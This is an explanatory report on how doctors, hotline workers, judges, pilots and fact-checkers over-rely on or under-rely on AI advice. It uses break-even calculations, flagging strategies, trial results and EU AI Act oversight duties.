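A hospital considering a prompt needs to know how many more of the system's errors its doctors would catch, and how many more correct answers they would reject. It can then use the earlier formula for team accuracy to decide whether to use the prompt.

Suppose a prompt lowers over-reliance by Δo and raises under-reliance by Δu. For a task with two options and a system with accuracy *a*,

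change in team accuracy = (1 − *a*)Δo − *a*Δu

The prompt helps only if (1 − *a*)Δo is greater than *a*Δu.

### One prompt at five levels of accuracy

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A system that is right 95 percent of the time makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If a prompt cuts over-reliance by 30 percentage points, doctors catch 15 more of those errors. But if it also raises under-reliance by just 3 points, they discard 28.5 more of the 950 right answers, and patients get 13.5 more wrong decisions overall. With a system that is right 80 percent of the time, the same prompt is worth having.

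| System accuracy | Extra errors caught | Extra right answers discarded | Net change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 15 | +135 |
| 80% | 60 | 24 | +36 |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | +3 |
| 95% | 15 | 28.5 | −13.5 |
| 99% | 3 | 29.7 | −26.7 |

The benefit and harm of this prompt cancel out when the system is right about 91 percent of the time (30 ÷ 33). At 95 percent, the system gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so the prompt helps only if it lowers over-reliance by more than 19 points for each point it raises under-reliance.

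The table counts every wrong decision equally, but doctors and patients rarely do. Suppose the 1,000 cases are moles that the system classified as harmless. Each error a doctor catches is then a cancer she would have missed, and each right answer she discards leads to a needless test. At 95 percent accuracy, the prompt is worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than 1.9 times as bad as a needless test (28.5 ÷ 15). If a missed cancer is ten times as bad, catching 15 cancers is worth 150 needless tests, and the prompt causes only 28.5.

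The same prompt would be a mistake for moles that the system called melanoma. It could help a doctor catch an error and spare someone a needless test, but it could also lead a doctor to reject a correct answer and miss a cancer. A hospital could therefore reasonably ask doctors to take a second look only at moles the system called harmless.

Prompts also take time. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 of them would take more than eight hours.

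### Prompting on the riskier cases

Suppose, again for illustration, that the software can flag 100 of the 1,000 cases, and that these contain 30 of the 50 errors. If only the flagged cases carry the prompt and it changes doctors' behavior as before, they catch 9 more errors and discard 2.1 more right answers, a net gain of 6.9 right decisions. The prompt takes 50 minutes instead of eight hours. On the other 900 cases, the prompt would have led doctors to catch 6 more errors but discard 26.4 more right answers.

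Selection helps because the system is right only 70 percent of the time on the flagged cases. Prompting on 100 random cases would not help, because they would contain about 5 errors, and doctors would catch 1.5 of them while discarding 2.85 right answers. At these rates, a prompt is worthwhile on any case where the chance of an error is above 9 percent (3 ÷ 33). If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless test, the threshold for "harmless" answers falls to about 1 percent. The hospital should then prompt on the unflagged cases too, because about 2 percent of those answers are wrong.

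The calculation assumes that doctors respond to a rare prompt as they would to a constant one. They might pay more attention to a rare prompt, but they might also take it to mean that the answer is wrong and reject more of the 70 right ones.

### Error rates in experiments and in practice

Researchers include a lot of wrong advice in their experiments so that they can study how people handle it. When half the advice is wrong, a prompt improves accuracy as long as it lowers over-reliance by more than it raises under-reliance. The illustrative prompt would raise accuracy by 13.5 points in such an experiment, but lower it by 1.35 points in a clinic whose system was right 95 percent of the time. In the trial that gave physicians a traffic light, half the recommendations were flawed, so its average gain is weak evidence of what a traffic light would do with a reliable system.

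In other experiments, the AI is wrong less often, but still more often than a hospital would probably accept. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI's suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations (36 percent). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested people with two AIs, one right 71 percent of the time and the other 64 percent. In the meal experiment, the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. The forcing steps improved accuracy by 19 points on those questions and reduced it by about 5 on the rest, so they would leave overall accuracy unchanged with a system that was right about 79 percent of the time. With a system that was right 95 percent of the time, they would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points.

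This correction is rough because it assumes people behave the same way when errors are rare. Users of a very reliable system may accept nearly everything, which leaves more over-reliance for a prompt to reduce. They may also learn that most prompts are false alarms and click through them.

### Low confidence

The simplest way to choose which cases to flag is by the model's confidence score. That works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning they match how often the answers are right. Of 100 answers with a score of 70 percent, about 70 should be right. If only 50 are, the model is overconfident. Developers can check this by sorting tested answers into groups with similar scores and counting the right answers in each group.

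If the model's scores are calibrated, a hospital can use the 9 percent threshold directly and flag every answer that scores below 91 percent. If the model is overconfident, answers that score 95 percent may be right only 85 percent of the time, and the hospital won't flag them. Developers can often correct this by replacing each score with the accuracy they measured for answers with that score.

Confidence scores help doctors choose which answers to check only if the scores are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration does not guarantee this. If a system gave every answer a score of 95 percent and was right 95 percent of the time, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for making that choice. Scores that are calibrated for the patients a system was tested on may also not be calibrated for a clinic where Lyme disease is three times as common.

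What users see on a flagged case also matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. The paper interprets the difference as over-reliance, although people did no worse on the AI's errors than they had without help. This gap did not appear when people instead answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers. When the software has low confidence about a rash, it could ask the doctor to describe the patches before it names any disease.

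### Disagreement between models

A hospital could also run two models and flag the cases on which they disagree. Suppose each makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases with two possible answers. If their errors are unrelated, they will share only two or three, and flagging disagreements will catch the rest. But models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If they share 25 errors, flagging disagreements will catch only half of each model's errors, and in the other 25 cases the doctor will see both models give the same wrong answer.

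Agreement between models can persuade people even when it should not. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some people also saw the AI's separate predictions from the photographs and the specifications. When the two predictions matched, these people followed the combined advice more often than people who saw only that advice. Yet the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the predictions matched.

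Showing people that the sources disagreed did not change their decisions. Ignoring the disagreement did them no harm in this experiment, because the researchers had made it uninformative. In a hospital, disagreement may well be a sign of error, and doctors might ignore it there too. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and telling users what the conflict means for the system's reliability. In the example with 25 shared errors, the screen could show that the first model's answer is right about half the time when the two disagree.

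A doctor who sees both answers may also choose the one she already favors. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with help from AI missed 3.9 percent of their chances to adopt a correct answer from the AI. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, that figure rose to 64.5 percent.

### Unusual inputs

Software can also compare each new photograph with the ones the model learned from, and flag those that differ greatly. This could catch a photograph of a child sent to a system that was tested only on adults, or a picture from a new camera. The flag helps because a model can give a confident answer about an image very different from those it learned from. But an unusual photograph may be easy to diagnose, such as one of an obvious rash next to a large tattoo. The system may also misdiagnose an ordinary photograph that the software would not flag, such as the one of the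 man with the tick bite.

### The rule of disagreement

Another way to choose cases is to compare the doctor's first diagnosis with the system's. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, the philosophers Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a rule of disagreement, under which the doctor and the system each make a diagnosis independently. The doctor can go ahead if the two match, but has to ask another physician for a second opinion if they conflict.

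Kempt and Nagel's argument is about responsibility as well as accuracy. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they decide to gather more evidence. A system cannot respond to a doctor's reasons, and current methods of explaining it leave her to interpret its output using her own assumptions. If it disagrees with her, she has to either accept a diagnosis she cannot confirm or reject it without being able to say why it is wrong. Kempt and Nagel compare this to consulting a colleague with an excellent record who gives a different diagnosis and then dies before the two can discuss it. They think she should not simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it, as a living physician could.

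The rule depends on the doctor making her own diagnosis first. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, acknowledge that she might look at the system's diagnosis first and fit her own to it. One solution they suggest is software that responds only to a diagnosis she has already made.

Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs justifying too. The doctor and the system may have reached the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and the doctor cannot find out which. If agreement and disagreement both require another physician, every case needs one, and the system makes diagnosis slower than before.

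Error rates give a reason to treat cases where the doctor and the system agree differently from cases where they disagree. Suppose each case has two possible answers, the doctor is right 75 percent of the time and the system 95 percent, and their errors are unrelated. The system is then wrong 1.7 percent of the time when they agree and about 14 percent of the time when they disagree, which is above the 9 percent threshold for the illustrative prompt.

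Those figures are too optimistic if the doctor and the system find the same cases difficult. *AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) calls an AI's agreement with a doctor's wrong diagnosis "false confirmation", and its simulations suggest this is common. If our doctor forgets to ask about tick bites, she and the system may both settle on pityriasis rosea, and under the rule nobody would look again. *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (Rosenbacke, 2026), a bachelor's thesis that analyzed 4,905 decisions by dermatologists, found that they rarely changed a diagnosis the AI had confirmed, whether it was right or wrong. Even the most accurate quarter of them could not reliably tell when a confirmed diagnosis was wrong.

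*Beyond AI advice* provides the best evidence on how a similar rule might perform. Under its rule, a second person settles any disagreement between the first person and the AI, and neither person sees the AI's answer. The paper calculated how accurate this rule would have been, using more than 41,000 judgments from ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and colonoscopy. In all ten datasets, the rule was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

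| When the AI contradicted the first person | Person who saw the advice | Independent tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer sided with the AI | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer went against the AI | 80% | 47% |

The tiebreakers therefore rejected less of the AI's wrong advice than people who saw it and had to decide for themselves. The rule still did better overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time and the tiebreakers accepted twice as much of its correct advice. So the main benefit of a second person in these datasets was that teams ignored the AI less often.

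No team worked under the rule, and the tiebreakers voted without hearing anyone's reasons, so the rule as tested differs from what Kempt and Nagel had in mind. It also did worse than advice with explanations when people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did barely better than chance.

A hospital would also have to compare the rule with accepting the system's answers. If doctors are right 75 percent of the time and all errors are unrelated, the rule raises accuracy from 80 percent to 86 percent with a weaker system but lowers it from 95 percent to 92 percent with a stronger one. The two approaches are equally accurate when the system is right 90 percent of the time. Above that level, the doctors outvote the system more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

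The main drawback is the need for an extra physician to break ties. In the datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, 22 to 49 percent of cases needed a tiebreaker. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found a similar rate, with clinicians and the AI initially disagreeing in 499 of 1,300 assessments. The AI was right in at least 379 of those 499, so a flag urging clinicians to doubt it whenever they disagreed would usually have steered them toward the wrong diagnosis.

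### When there is no single right answer

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) argue against any fixed rule for settling disagreements. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The patient is stable and afraid of bleeding again, so his physician would rather monitor him closely without treatment.

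Finding another physician might delay urgent treatment, and that physician might recommend a third option. Deferring to the system would ignore what the patient told Dr. Parker, while overruling it would discard whatever it detected in the data. She could choose a short course of blood thinners, which takes both views into account. Pozzi and colleagues think the best response depends on why Dr. Parker and the system disagree. They may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently or put different values on the risks.

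This is a good objection to using the rule for treatment decisions. It also applies to the break-even formula, which assumes that one answer is right. The objection is weaker for diagnosis, where the patient either has Lyme disease or does not. A hospital also has to program its software to do something when a doctor disagrees, even if that is only to ask her what information she has that the system lacks.

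### Confident errors and missing flags

Errors made with high confidence are the hardest to flag. The rash could set off none of the triggers, because the system assigns its diagnosis 95 percent confidence, a second model would probably give the same diagnosis, the photograph looks ordinary, and a doctor who has not asked about tick bites may agree. The score can be perfectly calibrated, since 95 percent of all patients with such patches have pityriasis rosea, but by the earlier calculation only 40 percent of those with a recent tick bite have it.

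Test results can expose some of these errors in advance. The invented label shows that the software sometimes mistakes Lyme disease for pityriasis rosea, so the software could display a question about tick bites whenever it answers "pityriasis rosea", at any confidence level. The question takes a few seconds and gives the doctor a specific reason to disagree, so it should lead her to discard fewer right answers than a general warning would. This approach works only for weaknesses that somebody has already found.

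Doctors who learn that flagged answers are the risky ones may also stop checking the rest carefully. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely makes errors, and then miss the few it does make. In the Kenyan clinics, the chance of a diagnostic error was about one in five even when a green tick appeared.

In the illustrative example, the 900 unflagged cases contain 20 errors. If doctors relaxed and their acceptance of those wrong answers rose by 35 percentage points, they would miss 7 more errors, which would cancel the net gain of 6.9 from the flags. But they would probably also reject fewer of the 880 right answers. If under-reliance fell by 1 percentage point, they would accept 8.8 more of those. Lower vigilance might therefore improve the total while making the system's most confident errors harder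 to catch, which would do more harm than good if those errors were missed cancers.

### Fitting prompts to the user

A prompt to question the AI's advice may help some doctors and harm others. In the ear study, professors accepted the AI's recommendation in 66 percent of disagreements, senior residents in 84 percent and junior residents in 80 percent. When professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was right 42 percent of the time. The study's totals imply that junior residents were right in 8 of 48 such cases, or 17 percent. If a prompt made junior residents reject more advice, they would probably discard many right answers, so it might be better to send their flagged cases to a senior colleague.

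The results in *Beyond AI advice* support this. Compared with getting AI advice, the least accurate people did 17 points better when their tiebreaker was one of the most accurate people, but about 1 point worse when it was another of the least accurate.

Seniority is still only a rough guide to how someone uses advice. Clinical training reduces the influence of a fluent AI explanation but does not remove it, according to Columbia University. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams that were good at answering questions were not necessarily good at using AI. One strong team ignored too much correct advice, one weak team accepted too much wrong advice, and teams in the middle struck the best balance. The paper suggests alerting experts when the AI is confident about a subject they have struggled with. For a doctor who ignores a good system, this prompt to accept advice may be more useful than a prompt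 to question it.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues argue in *Under what influence* that designers should base such choices on measured behavior. They analyzed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies and found that the AI's influence differed widely between studies. It was greatest for X-rays, while clinicians who read MRI scans tended to stick to their own answers and benefited less from the AI. Designers could use such measurements to set each user's display at the start, adjust it during use or change it in the next version. But a single doctor sees few of the system's errors, so it could take months to measure how she responds to them.

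### Testing with seeded errors

Seeded errors are wrong answers that testers include to see whether users catch them. Testers can take them from the system's real mistakes on old cases where the diagnosis is now certain, and show them with their original confidence scores and explanations. If testers instead reverse some right answers, they may create errors that no system would make, and they can't use the confidence scores to test whether the flags work.

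The system should be wrong as often in testing as it is in the clinic. If it is right 95 percent of the time, 1,000 test cases would include 50 errors. Testers should report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, and break each down by flagged and unflagged cases, to see whether doctors have become careless when no flag appears.

Such a test has to be large, mainly because a small rise in under-reliance is hard to detect. Testers need about 1,100 decisions with the prompt and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 8 percent. Twenty-two doctors with 50 cases each could supply one group, though testers would need more because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. Each group would include about 55 wrong answers, enough to detect a fall in over-reliance from 60 to 30 percent. A trial with six cases per doctor could easily detect the fall in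 over-reliance but miss the rise in under-reliance.

Testers also need a comparison group for whom the system generates suggestions but doesn't show them. In the simulated primary care consultations, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 57 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for physicians who never saw the suggestions. The 17-point difference could be due to chance.

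It is cheaper to start with a small test in which many of the system's answers are wrong, discard the prompts that don't reduce over-reliance even there, and test the rest at the realistic error rate. Once a design is in use, the hospital can occasionally add an old case with a wrong answer from the system to the doctors' list and reveal the correct diagnosis as soon as they respond, so that no current patient is at risk. It should tell staff about this practice and use it sparingly. Adding ten such errors per 1,000 cases would raise the number doctors see from 50 to 60, but adding 50 would double it and might make them more suspicious of the system than its real record justifies.

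## How the trade-off differs in courts, child protection and aviation

How much a user should question advice depends partly on her job. She can correct the software only if she has information it lacks and time to check its advice. She learns from her corrections only if she soon finds out whether they were right. In some jobs she never finds out, because nobody can establish the right answer.

| | What the user knows that the system may not | When the outcome is known | Time to decide | Can anyone establish the right answer? |
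|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a rash | The patient's history and an examination | Days or weeks, sometimes never | Minutes | Usually |
| Screening reports of child abuse | What the caller said | Months | Enough to look through records | Only partly |
| Setting bail | Arguments at a hearing, or a police statement | Up to two years | A short hearing or a review of papers | Not for an individual |
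| Responding to a cockpit alarm | The other instruments | Often within minutes | Sometimes seconds | Usually |
| Checking a factual claim | The source documents | At once, if the documents settle it | Minutes | Usually |

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that researchers have studied automation bias mostly in cockpits, diagnosis and industrial control, where there is a correct answer to find, and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting, where even the best model must sometimes be wrong. This suggests that over-reliance is the greater risk in diagnosis and under-reliance in forecasting. The German dermatologists are a counterexample, since they mostly ignored good advice when making diagnoses.

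### Child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, software has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the risks that the county will remove a child from home and that it will receive another report about the child. If the score for removal is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the report.

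Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had replaced some information about families with zeros. Workers had therefore seen some wrong scores, although most were right or nearly right. It would have been unethical to plant such errors in real reports of child abuse, but the accident let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen.

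The workers used the software. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among reports that should have fallen under the supervisor rule, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

They did not follow the score blindly, though. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. The social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. So the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile.

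Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all the reports that the software placed under the supervisor rule, and still investigated 57 percent of those it placed there by mistake. Having to ask a supervisor may have discouraged them from dropping these reports, or they may have thought a needless visit was better than a missed case of abuse.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest three reasons why workers resisted the errors, based partly on talks with county staff:

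- Workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong.
- They had learned to make these decisions before the software existed, so they knew how to read the records.
- The software showed a score with no explanation. A list of its inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

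The study could not test any of these, nor does it show that workers realized a score was wrong. A worker might read in the records that the county has investigated a family twice, while the software has counted no investigations. If she treats the score as one piece of evidence among several, she will investigate more of these families than the score implies, even if she never suspects a fault. This protects the children, but only while she keeps reading the records.

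When a report should have fallen under the supervisor rule, workers investigated it at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even one that was far too low. This is puzzling, because if the software caused the rise from 58 to 71 percent, the rise should not have appeared among reports with wrongly low scores. There may have been too few of these reports to measure the rate precisely, or something else may have changed when the software was introduced.

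Even a correct score is not enough to decide whether to investigate. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), which uses data from the same hotline, notes that the model predicts whether an investigation would end with the child's removal from home. A child can need help without needing to be removed. An investigation also burdens the family, while a missed danger can be fatal. The paper proposes learning from decisions on which experts are consistent. If almost every worker would investigate a certain kind of report, their agreement may reveal a risk that removals do not. But workers can also be consistently wrong, and software that learned from them would repeat their mistakes.

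### Bail decisions

Judges in much of the United States decide soon after an arrest whether to release someone or require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, helps them by scoring the risk that the person will miss court, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent crime. It uses age and eight facts about criminal history. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in Dane County for a man with three pending misdemeanor cases, one of them over a fight with his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, and the defense asked for a second chance. The official in charge called it "a close call" and released him, as the PSA recommended. He had heard both sides' arguments, which are not part of the PSA, and used its recommendation to decide between them.

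Researchers tested the PSA's effect by showing it to the judge in a random half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,891 first arrests in Dane County. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The table gives shares of all cases, first without the PSA and then with it.

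| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% → 76% | 42% → 48% |
| Judge set bail against a recommendation to release | 9% → 7% | 53% → 46% |
| Judge released against the recommendation | 21% → 17% | 5% → 6% |

The PSA raised agreement by about 6 percentage points in both places, although the Dane County judge started out more lenient than the PSA and the Utah judges much harsher. The share of people who had to post bail in Dane County stayed at about 25 percent. In Utah, judges released 24 percent of people without bail when they saw the PSA, compared with 18 percent when they didn't. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, likewise finds that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

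Utah judges probably had less reason to overrule the PSA than a judge at a hearing, because they decided from papers alone: the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and whatever criminal history they looked up. Even when they saw the PSA, they disagreed with it in about half of all cases. They may have thought it was wrong about the risk, or accepted its estimate but been less willing to take that risk.

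### Why a judge's disagreement is hard to grade

When a dermatologist overrules a system, a biopsy can show whether the dermatologist was right. Suppose a judge sets bail for someone whom the Public Safety Assessment recommended releasing, and the person is not arrested again. Nobody can tell whether the bail prevented a crime or was pointless, because nobody sees what the person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe.

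If the judge releases someone who is then arrested, the outcome is visible but doesn't prove that she misjudged the risk, because a few low-risk people will be arrested again even if every estimate is right.

A randomized trial can get around part of the problem by comparing groups. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people.

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
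| Released, then arrested | 140 | 146 |
| Released, not arrested | 560 | 574 |
| Bail set | 300 | 280 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: releasing someone who is then arrested, and setting bail for someone who would not have been arrested if released. Cases were assigned to the two groups at random, so both should include about the same number of people who would not have been arrested if released. With the PSA, the judge released 14 more of these people, so she must have set needless bail for 14 fewer. She also released 6 more people who were then arrested. The PSA therefore prevented 8 errors on balance, and this calculation doesn't require knowing what any of the people given bail would have done.

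In the real data from Dane County, seeing the PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate, and there was no clear evidence that it helped the judge choose the right recommendations to overrule. Following the PSA every time would have led to more needless bail than the judge's own decisions, especially for nonwhite defendants. A language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judge when given the same information as the PSA.

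Whether the judge or the PSA does better depends on how bad needless bail is. With new violent crime as the outcome, the judge's decisions were preferable if one needless bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as one release that led to a violent crime. Below that, the data were inconclusive. These results come from about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method.

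Imai and colleagues argue that even this way of counting errors leaves something out, because it treats bail as the right decision for anyone who would be arrested after release. They sort defendants into four types:

| | Not arrested if bail is set | Arrested even if bail is set |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested if released | Safe: bail is needless | Backlash: bail causes the new offense |
| Arrested if released | Preventable: bail works | Hopeless: bail makes no difference |

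A risk score can separate high-risk defendants from low-risk ones, but it doesn't measure whether bail would help. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant without bail because she thinks it wouldn't help could be right even if the score is accurate.

In Utah, whether the PSA improved decisions depended on how much weight Imai and colleagues gave to avoiding bail and to avoiding new arrests. Judges who saw the PSA set bail less often, so the PSA generally looked better when avoiding bail was given more weight. For some combinations of weights, the researchers could not tell from the data whether judges did better with the PSA or without it. The analysis also assumes that the researchers had all the information that influenced the judges. This is more plausible in Utah than in most courts because they obtained the same files as the judges.

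Trial results also arrive late. The Dane County trial covered cases from June 2017 to December 2019, according to the research organization MDRC (2023). *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that the county would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarized the trial's final report four years after that change took effect, and judges had been using the PSA in every eligible case in the meantime.

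A judge gets one-sided feedback on her decisions. She may hear that someone she released has committed a crime, but she never hears that someone she kept in jail would have been harmless. A prompt to question recommendations for release could make her more cautious without making her more accurate.

People can also use their discretion unfairly. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges overruled scores of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, they found no sign that race or neighborhood poverty made workers less willing to follow the software.

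### Automation bias in the cockpit

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in the 1990s, when computers had taken over much of pilots' monitoring. They distinguished omission errors, in which a pilot misses a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a pilot follows a wrong instruction even though other information contradicts it.

In one of their simulator studies, published in 1998, professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the other engine instruments looked normal. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Students who also had a computer aid that was usually right missed more problems than those who had only the gauges, because they tended to overlook whatever the aid failed to flag. They also followed the aid's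 wrong instructions when the gauges showed they were wrong.

These students had all the information they needed in front of them, unlike a judge deciding bail. They were also worse off with a good aid than with none, because it replaced a check they could have done well themselves. The same could happen to the hotline workers if they stopped reading the records.

Later experiments tested possible remedies. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews made as many of these errors as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. It is easier to remember to check an instruction than to look for a problem nobody has mentioned. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people show less automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions, and more when they are under time pressure or the task is complex.

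It is hard to say how much these experiments influenced pilot training, since airlines learned similar lessons from accidents. Pilots learn to compare automated information with their other instruments, and they rehearse rare failures in simulators, where they find out immediately whether they responded correctly. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation could weaken their skills. Hospitals could similarly protect diagnostic skill by having doctors regularly work without the software.

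The experiments give cockpit designers a reason to show each warning next to the readings that could confirm or contradict it. A pilot who gets an engine-fire alarm has no time to write down her own diagnosis, wait 30 seconds or ask for a second opinion, but she may have time to glance at the engine temperature.

### Showing people the source

Fact-checkers can often compare an answer with the documents it came from. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people online to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, people had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

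Everyone saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two documents the AI had based its answer on. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, while others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. The table shows how often people used the verdict.

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
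| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

People accepted right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones in every group. Explaining the verdict raised acceptance of both by similar amounts, much as written reasons did for lay people judging moles, but here the increases were not statistically significant.

All but three people opened at least one document, and 64 percent opened both for every claim. In earlier studies where people had to follow a link to another site, only 10 to 28 percent did so. Warren and colleagues think people read more here because the documents were on the same screen, which made checking easier.

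Explanations replaced some of this reading. Of the people without an explanation, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the other two groups. Reading less did no measurable harm in this experiment, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarized the documents. It could do harm if an explanation left out the passage that contradicted the verdict, because only a reader who opened the document would notice.

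The experiment does not prove that showing documents works better than showing explanations, because every group had the documents. The comparison relies on participants' own reports that they used the documents in 68 percent of decisions and the AI's explanation in 52 percent. Participants could also choose "Do more research" without penalty, so declining a correct verdict was not really a mistake.

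Across all participants, those who trusted the AI more used its verdicts more often, but the paper reports the opposite within each of the three groups. Both results are unlikely to be true because the groups did not differ in how much they trusted the AI, so one of the figures may be an error.

### What carries over from medicine

The value of independent information carries over best from one field to another. The hotline workers had the call and the records, just as the doctor has the patient's account of a tick bite. The fact-checking experiment suggests showing the original evidence on the screen alongside the software's account of it. Much of the doctor's evidence comes from the patient, so the question about tick bites would have to elicit it.

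Like clinicians, who tend to keep their first answers, judges changed their decisions only slightly when shown the PSA. But researchers knew which lesions were malignant, so they could tell that the dermatologists were wrong to keep their answers. A judge who ignores the PSA may be making a mistake, or she may be using something she heard at the hearing or placing a different value on liberty.

The break-even calculation is harder to use in court because it requires the change in the share of wrong recommendations that judges accept, and nobody can count all the wrong recommendations. A court could still show a prompt in a random half of cases and use the method from Dane County to estimate how many errors the prompt prevented or caused. The court would have to decide beforehand how many needless bail orders are as bad as one new crime.

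Seeded errors suit aviation even better than medicine, because a simulator can stage a false alarm without endangering anyone. They don't suit bail decisions, because researchers can learn from old cases only what happened to people whom judges released, who probably differ from those they detained. For the same reason, researchers can directly check a risk score's calibration only for the people released.

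Asking for a second opinion when the user and the system disagree would also work differently in courts and child protection. In Utah, it would have sent about half of all cases to another judge, who would have had the same papers and no better way to tell who was right. A hotline supervisor could at least call the family's doctor or school.

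## What law and liability ask of the person who reviews the output

Lawmakers often count on the person who makes the final decision to catch a system's errors, and they have required developers to give her the information she needs to do so. In most of the rules as written, then, the purpose of transparency is to help her check the output rather than to reassure her. But a right to disagree is of little use to a doctor who has no time to form her own view, or who expects a jury to punish her if she turns out to be wrong.

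### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act became law in 2024 and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software for credit scoring, assisting judges and sorting emergency patients, as well as many medical devices that use AI.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough that the organization using it can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Their instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. Most of this would fit on the one-page label for the rash system. Developers must also describe any features that help to explain the output, but Article 13 doesn't require a reason for every answer.

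Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system. Developers must design it so that these people can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its answer
- interrupt it safely.

The duty on automation bias is weaker than it may sound, because a person can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. Errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had taken a 20-hour course on AI. A hospital could plausibly meet this duty with a training session and an on-screen warning, without measuring how much wrong advice its doctors accept.

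Article 14 mentions only over-reliance. The German dermatologists mostly made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, and reminding them about automation bias could have led them to do so more often.

These duties fall on organizations rather than individual doctors. Article 26 requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. It doesn't set how much time they should have for each case. For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Requiring separate checks is sensible, since two-person crews in the cockpit experiments made as many automation errors as people working alone.

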